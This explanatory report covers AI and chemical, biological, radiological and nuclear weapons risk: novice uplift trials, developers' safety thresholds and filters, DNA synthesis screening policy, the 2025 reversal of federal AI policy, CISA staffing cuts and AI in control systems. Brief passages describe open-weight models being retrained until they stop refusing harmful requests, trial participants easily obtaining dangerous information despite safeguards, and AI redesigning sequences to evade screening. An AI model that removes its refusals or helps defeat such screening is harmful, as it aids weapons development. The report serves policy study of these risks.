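The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the explosive material, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes large industrial plants, and the governments that hold it keep it under guard. Much of the basic physics has been public for decades. A chatbot may explain the physics better than a textbook does, but the reader would still lack the material. AI could be more useful to a government that already has a nuclear programme and needs help with engineering.

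A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industrial firms use such material every day, and a crude device would take little scientific knowledge. An attacker would still have to acquire a dangerous amount of the material and survive handling it. AI can do little to help an attacker with either problem, though it might help a buyer deceive a seller.

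Chemical weapons require more skill. Scientists described the older nerve agents in print long ago, and some ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, but making and spreading a large quantity is difficult and can kill the maker. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had trained chemists and plenty of money, and it also tried and failed to make biological weapons.

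With biological weapons, knowledge and skill matter most. A pathogen can multiply and spread by itself, so an attacker needs only a small amount. The genetic sequences of many viruses are public, and companies sell custom-made DNA by post. But most people lack the skill to keep living material alive, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and work out why. Biologists call this tacit knowledge and usually learn it from colleagues in the laboratory. An AI adviser that can answer unlimited questions might replace some of that training. Biden asked for "a particular focus on biological weapons", and nearly all the published trials of uplift concern biology.

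Biologists also use AI design tools, which are trained on proteins or genomes and produce molecular sequences. In March 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded, in a study that Biden's order had required, that such tools could design simple molecules such as toxins but not a new virus. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used them to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria, not people, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Design tools mainly extend what experts can do, while a chatbot might let a beginner attempt what experts already know how to do.

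### Which department had which task

Biden divided the work among six groups of agencies. The deadlines below follow from the number of days he allowed.

| Body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Commission the National Academies' study of AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |
| DHS | Report to the president on how AI could help someone make CBRN weapons, and recommend how to oversee AI models | 27 April 2024 |
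| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 27 April 2024 |
| Department of Commerce, through NIST | Write guidance on red-team tests and start work on measuring dangerous abilities, including in biology | 26 July 2024 |
| Department of Energy | Plan tools to test whether models produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats | 26 July 2024 |
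| Agencies that fund life-science research | Make their grantees buy DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |

The Department of Energy was the obvious choice to test AI models for nuclear risks because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. An AI company can't easily check whether its model gives dangerous nuclear advice, since its employees may not be legally allowed to know the right answers, which NNSA staff do know. But Biden gave the department no power to demand a model from its developer or to stop a release, so its tests depended on the companies' consent.

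Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in November 2024 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been testing one of them in a classified setting since April. In August 2025 the company announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, the classifier was correct about 96 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't check most of this work, because the questions that would expose a model's weaknesses are secret.

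DHS completed its CBRN report in April 2024 and published it that June. Its Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction concluded that AI could make attacks easier for people at every skill level, and that gaps in US chemical and biological security rules increased the danger. The office mostly recommended guidelines and cooperation with developers. Biden had also invited proposals for regulating how companies train, release and publish models, but the report did not lead to a licensing scheme.

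A national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing of AI models among government agencies. The AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, would run voluntary, unclassified tests. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Department of Energy would lead classified tests of nuclear and radiological risks. For chemical and biological risks, Energy, DHS and the institute only had to plan future classified tests, although AI seemed most likely to help attackers in biology.

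In November 2024 the institute set up an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Its first members came from Defense, Energy, DHS and the National Institutes of Health. They would share specialists and laboratories, and jointly develop tests and assess AI models. The arrangement resembled the sector model in that the members had expertise but the group could not order a company to change or withdraw an AI model.

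### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

The earliest evidence came from a one-hour exercise that Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in June 2023. Students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics, and the chatbots named pathogens that could cause one and gave general guidance. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

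RAND, a research institute, added that comparison in January 2024. Christopher Mouton and colleagues divided 36 people into 12 teams and gave them seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts who graded the plans found serious flaws in both groups' work and no statistically significant difference between the groups. The models often refused to answer, so the study showed more about the products then on sale than about the knowledge in the underlying models.

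OpenAI published a larger test the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The biologists appeared to benefit more, perhaps because they knew what to ask, and later studies pointed to the same explanation.

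### Better test scores and stricter safeguards in 2025

By early 2025 the models were much better at biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and its partners developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that test whether a person or model can identify the likely problem from a description of a failed experiment. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own areas of expertise, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. The experts scored low partly because each question requires picking out all the correct statements from a list. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists.

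AI companies had written safety frameworks that set in advance how dangerous a model could become before it would need stronger protections. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. OpenAI set its "High" level at meaningful help for a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. Its higher "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one.

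In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards that included filters on dangerous conversations and better protection against theft of the model. In the company's own trials, the model had notably helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step in July, treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level in biology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. None of them had shown that a novice could build a weapon with AI.

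An outsider can't easily tell when a company has to act on such a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The federal sector assessments of 2024 had a related weakness, since none estimated the level of each risk.

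### The trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 are the best public evidence on what beginners gain from AI, and they seem at first to conflict. Both used models from around mid-2025.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical training but little biology, worked on programming and design problems, most of them on one task each. The questions came from eight sets related to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

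A critic writing in *Novice Uplift?* pointed out that novices with AI still got most answers wrong, as accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to only 17 per cent. Those rounded rates give a ratio of 3.4; the figure of 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

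The participants reported few obstacles. Nearly 90 per cent had little difficulty getting information that could be dangerous, despite the safeguards on the models.

Experiments in a real laboratory gave weaker results. In 2025, Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos, an Energy Department national laboratory, published a pilot study in which ten novices did a routine molecular biology task. Those with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are too few to tell a real effect from chance.

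The non-profit Active Site then ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no teacher, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

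Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, many more than did. With so few finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

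Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit fits these results best, and a very large one is unlikely.

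### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

The tests and the laboratory trial measured different things. In a test, the model answers a precise question written by an expert. A novice in a laboratory has to recognise that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. On the Virology Capabilities Test, recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own, while novices using AI scored 28 per cent, so much of the models' knowledge did not make it into the novices' answers.

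Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, probably because videos let them watch someone's hands. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

Hong and colleagues also found that the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Bad advice therefore hindered participants, as did their lack of tacit knowledge. An expert would have spotted some of these errors, but a single error could delay a beginner by days.

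There is also a mathematical reason. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, the chance of completing several tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose that AI triples a novice's chance of making a sound plan, from 0.2 to 0.6, but leaves the chance of carrying it out in the laboratory at 0.1:

- Without AI: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- With AI: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

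In this example, a written test would show a large improvement in planning. In a trial with 77 people in each group, researchers could expect about two successes without AI and five with it, a difference that luck could easily hide. Tripling the chance of success could still matter to a government worried about thousands of possible attackers, even though almost all of them would fail. The actual results suggest a smaller effect.

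The Active Site trial is not conclusive evidence of how dangerous AI is now. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, and the models they used are now several generations old.

### From uncertain help to restricted models in 2026

Developers became more worried as their models improved. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user, and launched it in 2026 with broad filters that passed many biology questions to a less capable model. In August the company rewrote the filters, which diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions in testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so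 some professional researchers can't use Fable 5 for their work.

The filters have to allow for scientists because the same information can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Scientists may also be the people AI helps most. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used AI to plan a dangerous project earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% without it. No plan was fully workable.

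In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned working scientists in five cases where their work could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that the company could not say that they intended harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run trusted access programmes, which check a researcher's identity and purpose before unlocking more capable tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change that year to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so the company can still revise its own standard for acting.

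Experts disagree about how serious these risks are. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that the few who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply the expertise. Whether his fear is justified depends partly on how many people have the motive but lack the expertise, which the laboratory trials don't measure.

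University of Cambridge research published in July 2026, cited by The Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices, which are conventional weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one.

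Developers can restrict only the models they control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Researchers at RAND therefore recommend several layers of defence, including controls on physical materials, which work the same way whichever model an attacker uses. One of these researchers, Steph Guerra, built up the government's capacity to test models at NIST. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra describes a strategy meant to reduce misuse without blocking legitimate research.

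### Chemical plants and radioactive sources

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the main federal programme for keeping dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, began in 2007 and ended three months before Biden signed his order. Companies had to tell DHS if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. CISA ran the programme and ranked the sites by risk. Around 3,200 high-risk sites needed an approved security plan that covered fences, computers and staff. CISA inspected these sites and checked employees' names against the government's terrorist watchlist.

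Congress had always authorised the programme for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the legal authority expired on 28 July. CISA could no longer inspect sites, enforce their plans or screen their staff under the programme, though it could still offer advice and voluntary visits. Other agencies' rules on chemical accidents remained, but rules meant to prevent leaks do not necessarily prevent theft.

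Biden asked DHS how AI might help someone make a chemical weapon just after the lapse had removed the department's strongest means of protecting the ingredients. Control over those ingredients matters more if AI makes it easier to learn how to make a weapon from them.

Radioactive materials have a permanent licensing system, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs with about 40 states under agreements. Hospitals and companies need a licence to buy all but the least dangerous sources. The NRC ranks sources by danger on an international five-category scale. Owners of sources in the two most dangerous categories must monitor the material, control access to it and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach it. Sellers of these sources must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator.

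The rules for the third category were looser. In 2022 GAO investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy material in that category from two American sellers, then refused the deliveries. GAO warned that someone could combine such purchases into a more dangerous amount. The investigators forged the licences without AI, which may now make convincing forgeries easier to produce. Sellers can avoid relying on a licence's appearance by confirming every licence with the regulator.

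### Screening orders of DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA make it from sequences that customers send as text files. Before making anything, they can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Companies began to take precautions after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). By the mid-2000s, they had software for voluntary screening.

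Under Biden's order, OSTP tried to use research funding to make this more consistent. It released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. Federally funded life-science researchers would have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the requirement was likely to apply from 26 April 2025.

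Nine days after that date, President Trump signed a new order on biological research. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, records that departments then had to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was due in August 2025 but arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, a stricter standard required suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted eleven days before the deadline that the promised guidance had not appeared.

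The White House issued its new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main duties. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

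The government can enforce these duties more easily than the earlier ones. NIST will test suppliers and their software instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 if NIST has the money to do its part.

A privately funded laboratory can still order from a supplier that does no screening, because the policy applies only through federal grants. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, called the industry's own arrangements "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he argues that responsible suppliers lose orders to those that skip the checks. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything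 in the databases. Compulsory screening would not solve that problem unless the screening software also improved.

Only Congress can extend the screening duty to every supplier. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) outlines S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, and NIST would provide a place to test screening tools. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in June calling for such legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers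 might also adopt American requirements to keep access to the American market.

The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

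## 2025: the order is revoked and federal work pauses

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required departments to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

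The revocation mainly affected officials, who no longer had to carry out Biden's instructions, and developers of the largest AI models, who no longer had to report to the government. Nothing changed that week for managers of waterworks or power stations, because Biden's plan had not yet imposed any duties on operators.

### What stayed in force

An executive order is an instruction from a president to the executive branch. It can direct departments to use powers that Congress has given them, but it can't give them new powers, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval. Statutes stay in force until Congress changes them, and a regulator's existing rules don't lapse when a president revokes an order.

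Under the 2021 defence act, sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) still had to assess risks to their sectors. The EPA could keep studying AI in waterworks as part of that duty, but it no longer had to write a separate annual AI assessment.

Regulators also kept their powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still oversaw the protection of nuclear plants against deliberate attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives pipelines as another example. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had long been able to regulate pipeline security but relied on voluntary standards until 2021, when a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The TSA then ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments,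 duties that apply whether or not an intruder uses AI.

Operators could also still follow the voluntary guidance from NIST and DHS, but the revocation removed the instruction to turn suitable parts of the DHS guidelines into rules.

### Assessments, developer reports and the safety institute

After the revocation, an agency that finished its second yearly assessment of AI did so by choice.

The reporting duty for AI developers also ended. Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reports, so no regulation kept the duty in force. For the time being, the federal government had to rely largely on what developers chose to disclose about their training plans and safety tests.

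The AI Safety Institute, which had voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission. He argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for back doors and oppose foreign rules that Lutnick considered burdensome for American companies.

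Testing whether a model could help someone break into a control system fit this mission well. But CAISI could not compel developers to submit their models. Like the reporting requirement in Biden's order, its testing also did not normally cover the small programs that operators install.

### The end of the advisory councils

DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees on the day of Trump's inauguration. In a memo quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, the acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". In March the department abolished several of the committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, which had existed for less than a year. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy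 as the basis for the terminations.

The notice also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which probably mattered more to operators. Since 2006 it had allowed officials and companies to discuss security in private, under an exemption from the law that generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public. A power company has good reason not to describe an unfixed flaw at an open meeting. Companies could keep meeting through the sector councils they run, but the Congressional Research Service warned that they might share less without the promise of confidentiality.

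Some observers hoped for a better arrangement. In April 2025, then Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said she would revive the council in a more active form. Its successor took more than a year to arrive, as Edwards reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (2026).

### The review of Memorandum 22

The revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect NSM-22, his separate infrastructure memorandum of April 2024. Trump addressed that memorandum on 18 March 2025 in Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. He wanted state and local governments, and individuals, to take more responsibility for preparing for emergencies. He also wanted to replace the "all-hazards" approach that Obama had adopted in 2013 with a "risk-informed" one.

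The order gave the national security adviser three main tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deadlines were 17 June 2025 for a National Resilience Strategy, 14 September for recommendations on whether to revise, rescind or replace NSM-22 and related policies, and 13 December for a national register of risks. In February 2026 the service's researchers could find no public copy of the strategy or the register, and did not know whether the adviser had made the recommendations.

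Trump had ordered a review of the memorandum without revoking it, but DHS told GAO that work to implement it had stopped during the review. The pause affected the assessments that SRMAs were supposed to write every two years and the plans for minimum security requirements that were to follow.

It also delayed fixes to the AI assessments. DHS had first promised to improve its guidance, as GAO recommended, by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and the new target was 31 March 2027.

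DHS attributed the delay to the pause, although the AI assessments had come from Biden's AI order and not from NSM-22. This was probably because, once Trump had revoked the AI order, NSM-22 was the main presidential instruction that still called for regular sector assessments, so new AI guidance would have to fit into its process. Officials may have thought it wasteful to write instructions for a process that the White House was about to redesign. Still, the missing advice on likelihood was a modest addition to an existing template, and the law had continued to require sector risk assessments.

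DHS expected guidance for the departments in June 2026. It told GAO that the guidance would conclude the review, but that agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the changes.

### What appeared in June 2026

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out that month, a year late. It is a short statement of general aims and does not mention SRMAs or NSM-22. Its one sentence on how the sectors are governed calls for fewer redundant advisory bodies, clearer roles and revised requirements for risk assessment, but does not specify which bodies, roles or requirements should change.

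The government appears to have published neither the more detailed guidance that DHS had described nor a replacement for NSM-22, though officials may have circulated drafts privately. This left the SRMAs with their sectors and statutory duties but no published guidance on what their future assessments should contain.

The strategy mentions AI as a technology for the country to build and adopt, but does not discuss its dangers to infrastructure. Its approach to risk could still affect how departments assess those dangers. The White House wants to quantify risk using realistic assessments, and to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An agency that followed this advice would have to estimate likelihood, which GAO had asked for. But few AI failures had occurred in infrastructure by the time of the first assessments, so an official could also dismiss a serious AI risk as speculative.

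The risk register might have settled some of these questions, but it was still unfinished in October 2026, ten months after its deadline. In a strategy published that month, CISA promised to help the White House develop the register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA also planned to move away from all-hazards approaches and concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that the agency would also build frameworks allowing SRMAs, states and communities "to act locally".

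### The administration's case

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, arguing that regulation would slow American companies and help their foreign competitors. Some Republicans had objected to the order from the start. Senator Ted Cruz had criticised a draft for creating "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures".

The argument about infrastructure mostly concerned who should pay and who should decide. The White House argued in its resilience strategy that states had come to rely on federal money for predictable problems and so had too little reason to prepare for them. Under the strategy, the federal government would set a national direction, share information about threats and step in when an event was too large for a state or company to handle.

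The Congressional Research Service said this approach might lead states to invest more, try different methods and copy the ones that worked. But it warned that states might have to duplicate federal work without enough money, and that information about risks is generally more useful when more people pool it. For example, if the same AI product misjudges water demand in towns in five states, a national body that receives all five reports can quickly spot the common fault, while each state alone may see only one odd failure.

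The administration accepted that AI could create some dangers for infrastructure. Its *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, mostly uses "infrastructure" to mean the data centres, chip factories and power supplies that AI companies need, but one part deals with the security of critical infrastructure. It recommends that:

- DHS set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, with help from CAISI and the White House's national cyber director, to circulate warnings about AI threats among the sectors;
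- DHS advise companies on how to fix and respond to weaknesses specific to AI;
- federal agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with companies;
- CISA revise its instructions for responding to cyber incidents so that they cover AI systems.

The plan also states that AI used in safety-critical work should be able to detect changes in its own performance and signs of attack, such as corrupted data. At the water utility, an alarm would go off when the pump-scheduling program's forecasts begin to drift from actual demand. Under the plan, CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, and NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

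These recommendations had no deadlines, placed no duty on operators, and did not revive the yearly sector assessments. The plan covered attacks and information sharing, as Biden's order had, but it had no equivalent to his instruction to turn guidelines into rules. Much of the work would fall to DHS and CISA, which was losing staff quickly.

### CISA's lost staff

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*, a fall of about 28 per cent. Around 600 people accepted a single buyout offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, and DHS reportedly moved some employees to immigration enforcement. Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026) reports that the agency also lost members of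 its red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses.

The administration wanted further cuts in the offices that worked most closely with the sectors. Its 2026 budget request would have reduced CISA's spending on risk management, which pays for analysis of risks that cross sectors, from $133.9 million to $36.4 million. Spending on work with outside partners, including CISA's own duties as an SRMA, would have fallen from $99.7 million to $37.5 million. The request would also have closed the DHS office that wrote the 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons, and moved $237.8 million of its funding to CISA. In March 2026 the House passed a bill with a smaller cut, giving CISA $2.6 billion, compared with the $2.38 billion requested and $2.87 billion the year before, the Congressional Research Service reported.

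Officials said the cuts would remove duplicate advisers and programmes and return CISA to its core work of defending federal networks and coordinating with infrastructure operators. The White House also accused the agency of taking part in censorship, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Trump had been hostile to the agency since 2020, when it contradicted his false claims of widespread electoral fraud.

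Criticism came from both parties. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop in February 2026 that many of CISA's best people had left. Others who had worked with the agency said it was much weaker, even at its core tasks, and some organisations had begun looking elsewhere for help. Many of these sources were anonymous, and a few also described things that were going well.

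States were supposed to take on more of the work, but they were also losing federal support. In March 2025 the administration cancelled funding for a centre that shares warnings about cyber threats with state and local governments. The money was half of the centre's operating budget for the rest of the fiscal year. By September, state officials were reporting less help from CISA's regional offices.

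Nobody has published a good measure of how the cuts affected infrastructure security. Headcounts indicate how much work an agency can attempt, but not how many attacks it would have prevented. In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, writing that "little is known" about the effects on CISA's services.

By then the administration had begun to change course, though not consistently. Its 2027 budget proposal would have eliminated nearly 900 more positions at CISA, yet in June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 employees in essential roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Adding 600 people to the December 2025 total would give CISA about 2,990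 employees, some 300 fewer than in January 2025. The actual number will probably be lower because CISA lost more staff during a DHS shutdown in early 2026.

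## AI inside control systems: failures, attacks and the 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA on 3 December 2025, is the main official advice on AI in American control rooms. It covers the AI that operators install in their own plants. Eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, helped write it.

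### From advice to action

Operators use AI in four main ways. Forecasting programs predict how much water or electricity customers will need. Fault detectors compare readings, such as a pump's vibration, with those of healthy machines. Other programs advise staff. In 2025 California's grid operator prepared to pilot software called Genie, which scans outage reports and writes summaries for engineers to review, according to Hindustan Times' *One US state is using AI to fight power cuts*. A few systems control equipment directly. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes one that researchers have moved from simulation to real grid hardware, then to two sites in Lubbock, Texas.

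According to CISA and its partners, predictive programs run close to the equipment, sometimes inside the controller, while large language models are typically used in business offices on data exported from the plant. But suppliers are building more AI into the equipment. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, reports that modern relays, which detect faults on power lines, are gaining AI features that automate some controls.

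A program's error is more dangerous when nobody has to approve its commands. For example, a program might underestimate a town's demand for water one night. If it only advises, an operator who knows about a large fire in the town can ignore the forecast and fill the tank. If it controls the pump, it pumps too little and the tank starts to empty. Staff have six hours to notice if a full tank holds 600 cubic metres and loses 100 an hour. On a power line, a wrong command can open a breaker in a fraction of a second, before anyone can react.

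Security software is also starting to act on its own. An ordinary intrusion detector alerts an engineer, who decides what to do. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that reads six counts of network packets and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. If the agent mistakes normal traffic for an intruder, its reboot interrupts the service.

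### Conditions unlike the training data

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past records, and its predictions can go wrong when conditions no longer resemble those records. Suppose a power company trains a fault detector on five years of readings from a generator that ran day and night. The company then starts switching the generator off at noon, when solar power is plentiful, and restarting it at dusk. Each restart heats and shakes the generator in ways that do not appear in the records. The detector may report a fault every evening, and if engineers widen its limits to stop the alarms, it may miss a cracked blade.

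The change can also be gradual. Engineers use the term drift when a model becomes less accurate because sensors age, pumps wear or customers' habits shift, even though nobody has changed the program.

The agent that Pogorelec describes learned from 14 days of network traffic, which probably did not include a yearly maintenance shutdown or a severe storm. Traffic might look abnormal during such events, when an unnecessary reboot could also do the most harm.

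### False alarms and missed faults

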